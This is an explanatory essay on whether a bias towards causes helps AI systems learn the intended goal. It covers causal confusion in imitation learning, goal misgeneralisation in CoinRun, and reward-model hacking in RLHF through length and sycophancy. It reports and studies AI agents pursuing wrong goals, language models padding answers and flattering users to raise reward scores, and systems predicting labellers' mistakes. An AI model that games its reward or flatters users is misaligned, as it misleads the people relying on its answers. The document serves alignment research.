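A system can predict well and still pursue the wrong goal. Its designers see only how it behaves in training, where several goals may lead to the same behaviour. Which goal it learns then depends on its inductive bias, as in the earlier example of the cow and the grass. A bias towards causes helps when the wrong goal relies on an effect or a coincidence, but much less when it relies on something that produced the reward.

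### Copying an effect of the expert's action

In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a network learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. An identical network that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

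Suppose the expert brakes for ten consecutive frames out of every hundred, and the light comes on one frame late. Braking whenever the light is on matches the expert in 98 of the 100 frames, all except the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. But a car that follows this rule never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. Putting the network in control therefore causes a distribution shift, as letting a predictor choose the treatments in a hospital did.

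De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. Some networks received the expert's previous action as an extra input, while others received random noise or the unaltered game images. All of them predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. With enough demonstrations, the networks that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's score. The networks that did see it needed many more demonstrations to approach that score, or never approached it.

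They also cite a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which Dequan Wang and others compared networks with and without a record of the car's recent path.

| Measure | With the record | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out expert data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

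The collision counts vary widely (6.49 ± 5.72 with the record), and the experiment doesn't prove that the network copied its past actions. But ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the network with the record predicted new expert data better than the one without it.

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose has two steps:

1. Train one network with randomly chosen inputs hidden, so that it contains a policy for every subset of the inputs.
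2. Run some of these policies, record the total reward of each run, and use linear regression to estimate which inputs raise it.

On the two control tasks, this method found the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of runs. A variant that queries the expert for the right action in situations where the policies disagree worked on the control tasks but not on the Atari games.

Passive data would not have been enough to identify the causes. In a control task where a car has to climb a hill, the researchers measured how much information each input gave about the expert's action once the previous state and action were known. The two true causes gave 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the copied action gave 0.027. A standard causal search would have identified none of the three as a cause, because the past almost completely determines the present state.

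Later methods use other information to distinguish causes from inputs that merely occur alongside them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the previous action is the misleading input, so it needs no access to the environment during training. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look. Gaze could help in an example from *CIVIL* (2025), where a robot learns to find a cup by looking at the bowl that always stood beside it.

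### Going right instead of reaching the coin

In reinforcement learning, the system learns from rewards instead of an expert's actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

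When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still avoid obstacles but used that skill for the wrong goal, a failure the researchers call goal misgeneralisation. To find out what the agent was pursuing, they made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, so it was trying to move right rather than to reach the wall.

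The network's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. Training had therefore produced two different wrong goals in one system.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, even though an agent that missed every one of those coins would have lost only 0.2 points per level on average. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level also taught an agent to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the test levels without any reward information reportedly went for the coin.

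It is less clear that a bias towards causes would have helped without such changes. In the original levels, "touching the coin produces the reward" and "reaching the end produces the reward" are both causal hypotheses, and both fit every level. A person would guess the coin because coins are usually worth something in games. A general preference for causes doesn't include such beliefs about which things are likely causes, like the rats' readiness to blame illness on taste. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across varied environments might help, but this too requires levels where the coin is somewhere else.

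### Reward models for language models

For chatbots, the reward often comes from a reward model, a network that scores answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns scores r that fit their choices:

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the better answers in the comparisons were often longer, the reward model may reward length itself. The language model can then raise its score by padding its answers, which weakens the link between length and quality. The reward model can come to reward agreement with the user in the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals it.

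Collecting more comparisons may not solve this. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which learned reward functions still relied on the wrong features after many comparisons.

One approach is to penalise dependence on a cue that the engineer names, such as length. Ideally, an answer's score would not change if only its length changed. It is hard to halve a 100-word answer without changing anything else, so *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) groups answers by length and penalises differences between the groups' score distributions. The "unconditional" version compares all the answers, while the "conditional" version compares preferred answers with each other and rejected answers with each other.

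The choice of penalty matters if length and quality really are related. Suppose that 60% of long answers and 40% of short ones are good, that people always prefer the good ones, and that a perfect reward model gives 1 to good answers and 0 to the rest. The average score is then 0.6 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones, so this perfect model incurs the unconditional penalty. It avoids the conditional penalty because every preferred answer scores 1, whatever its length.

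To test for sycophancy, Wang and colleagues added the words "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the rest. All 50 sampled answers used this phrasing for 92.67% of test prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. Because the user's guess in these prompts was correct, the experiment measured a habit of phrasing rather than a willingness to endorse false beliefs.

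The penalty can also remove useful information. In film reviews with an artificial link between a topic and positive opinions, an ordinary reward model led to an average accuracy of 73.9% on reviews that mentioned the topic. The unconditional penalty raised this to 88.0%, but the conditional one lowered it to 57.6%.

Crome, a method from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, doesn't require anyone to name the misleading cues. A language model lists what makes an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these respects. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also sees pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and learns to score them equally, since neither answers that question. The loss for such a tie is

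−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the scores and σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ). It is smallest when Δ is 0.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. RRM is an earlier method that also adds training pairs.

| Category | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
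| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

These figures are for a model that compares two answers directly. When the model scored each answer separately, Crome's average was still the highest, but its accuracy on difficult chat was 65.8%, below RRM's 69.2%. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 changes that preserve an answer's meaning, such as paraphrasing. When each reward model chose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%, and the rest were ties.

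*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a third method, which splits the network's internal representation into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part. Only the causal part determines the score. A second network tries to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training makes this prediction as hard as possible.

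Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models, better chatbots and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy, but their training objective doesn't clearly explain these results. If length predicts preferences in the training data, removing everything predictive from the non-causal part pushes length into the causal part. A separate penalty limits how much information the causal part holds. This may remove weak cues, but a strong misleading cue should remain.

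The developers of all three methods measured the gains themselves. *RewardExplainer* (2026) lists the Crome paper as an ICLR 2026 paper. ICLR is a major machine-learning conference, but peer review is not independent replication. People or language models decide what counts as causal. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that "true" causality in their method means what the user believes to be true, and Srivastava and colleagues rely on a language model's list of good qualities. The results support adding well-chosen comparisons more than they support a general bias towards causes.

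### The case for causality in alignment

Alignment researchers hope causality will help with more than reward models. Hobbhahn and Seiler argue that transformative AI will plausibly need causal models of the world, so its safety depends partly on how it acquires them. A slightly wrong causal model can make good predictions in training and bad ones elsewhere. Hobbhahn and Seiler also expect causal models to need less data. A full table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no variables requires 2²⁰ − 1 numbers, more than a million, but only 4 × (2⁵ − 1) = 124 are needed if the variables fall into four independent groups of five.

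But that saving comes from the independence of the groups, not the direction of the causal arrows. A non-causal model with the same groups built in would need the same 124 numbers. Schölkopf and colleagues' other argument relies more directly on causality. They would expect a change such as global warming to leave most mechanisms unchanged, in which case a causal model would have to relearn only a few.

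Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, add that many concepts in safety research are causal. For example, the claim that a system manipulated someone is about how it influenced that person's beliefs or actions, and usually about its intentions. A causal definition could help researchers test for manipulation.

Causal diagrams may also help developers predict when a stand-in for the intended goal will fail. Suppose developers train a tutoring system on pupils' ratings because clear explanations improve both ratings and learning. If flattery also raises ratings but not learning, developers who include an arrow from flattery to ratings in their diagram can predict that ratings will become misleading once the system can flatter. They could then measure learning separately before they release the system. The tutor itself doesn't need a causal bias for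 this to work, but its developers do need to draw the right diagram.

### When the interventions are just more training data

Suppose a system has to answer whether there is a dog nearby. It could learn to report whether there is a dog, or to predict whether a human labeller would think so. Dogs cause barking and labellers' opinions do not, so a bias towards causal structure seems to favour the intended answer.

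If we define causation by interventions, though, the two answers differ only when something makes the labeller wrong, such as a recording of a bark behind a closed door. Developers who can create such cases, and who know the right answers, can add them to the training data, and ordinary training will then penalise the system for predicting the labeller's mistake. If they can't create such cases, they have no interventions from which a causal method could learn the difference.

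The experiments above mostly fit this objection. The CoinRun researchers moved some coins but did not change the learning algorithm. Crome adds edited answers and pairs of answers labelled as ties to the training data.

Asking people about imagined situations in which the labeller is wrong may not remove the need for real interventions, because the system could learn to predict what people would say about those situations. This is only slightly harder than predicting what they say about the real one.

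Another idea is to require the system's answers to satisfy the independences that people expect. If A causes B and B causes C, with no other link, then A and C are independent once B is known. But people's beliefs about A and C can still depend on each other. For example, someone who learns only that A + C = 10 will expect a low C if A is high, whatever B is. Human concepts are also coarser than the real variables, so even correct answers may not satisfy the expected independences exactly.

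A subtler test is to examine why the answers fit together. The link between A and B should be enough to explain why the intended answers are related in the expected way, but explaining the same relation between predictions of the labeller's beliefs may require working through everything the labeller observed. Needing that much extra computation to explain a simple relation would be a warning sign, but turning this test into a training method is an open problem.

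The main remaining argument for a causal bias is that it could reduce the number of separating cases a system needs. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of predicting the labeller, and each separating case shifts the odds by a factor of 10 towards the intended answer. The learner needs three cases to reach even odds, but would need only one if a causal bias had reduced the starting odds to 10 to 1. Saving two cases matters little if each is a recording of a bark, but much more if each requires experts to find an error that fooled every labeller. If there are no separating cases, the starting odds alone determine which answer the system learns to give.

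The imitation experiments provide some evidence of such a saving. On a simulated hopping robot, de Haan and colleagues' method needed tens of runs, while GAIL, which has no causal component and trains the imitator's behaviour to resemble the expert's, needed about 1,500 to do as well. The extra input did not noticeably confuse GAIL, so enough interaction could replace the causal search on this task. On the Atari games, however, GAIL never did better than chance.

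A causal bias can also favour the wrong answer, because the labeller's opinion is the direct cause of the training label. A system biased towards the causes of its labels may therefore learn to predict the labeller. Reward models have the same problem. Wang and colleagues' diagram includes an arrow from the misleading cue to people's choices, since people sometimes prefer an answer because it flatters them. Flattery then causes the preference, but not the quality that developers want. The brake light was an easier case because it had no effect on the expert.

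### Seeing causes that are not there

Hobbhahn and Seiler worry about giving machines the human habit of seeing too many causes, and this worry applies to any strong causal bias. They suspect people have this habit because missing a real cause was more likely to kill our ancestors than imagining a false one. After an election, for example, commentators offer many simple stories about the one thing that decided it. A powerful system with the same bias would have "the causal model of a political pundit rather than a scientist". Language models might learn the bias from human writing even if no engineer builds it in.

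Such errors could add up quickly in a reward model. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 features of an answer affect its quality, and that a learner accepts all ten but also 5% of the others. About 50 of the roughly 60 features it accepts would be irrelevant, and a language model could exploit any of those 50.

A commenter on Hobbhahn and Seiler's post suggests comparing different causal models, including some without any causal link, and keeping those that best predict both observations and the results of interventions. This would eliminate many false causes, just as a controlled trial can show that a medicine doesn't work. But the system would have to experiment. Running a dozen faulty policies is harmless in an Atari game but not in a car, and Hobbhahn and Seiler worry about the harm a system could do by intervening in the real world.

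They also point out that correlations are often enough. Someone who hears an alarm can be careful without knowing what set it off, although the best response may depend on whether the cause was a fire or an earthquake.

### A causal model does not choose the goal

Even a perfect causal model would not determine what goal a system pursues. It lets the system predict what each action would lead to, but a doctor who wants to cure a patient and a poisoner who wants to kill one could use the same predictions. The theorem on robust agents implies that both would need a causal model to succeed under enough different conditions.

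In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. A preference for causes would not have steered the agent away from keys, because picking up a key does help to open a chest. The agent had to value keys only as a means of opening chests, but keys were scarce in training, so an agent that valued them for their own sake also did well there.

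Sometimes the training fits more than one goal that the designers could have meant. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, which the agent couldn't learn from any causal model of the maze.

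Better causal knowledge could make a wrong goal more harmful. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. In CoinRun, an agent with the wrong goal that understood the enemies and obstacles perfectly would still run past the coin, and would do so more reliably.
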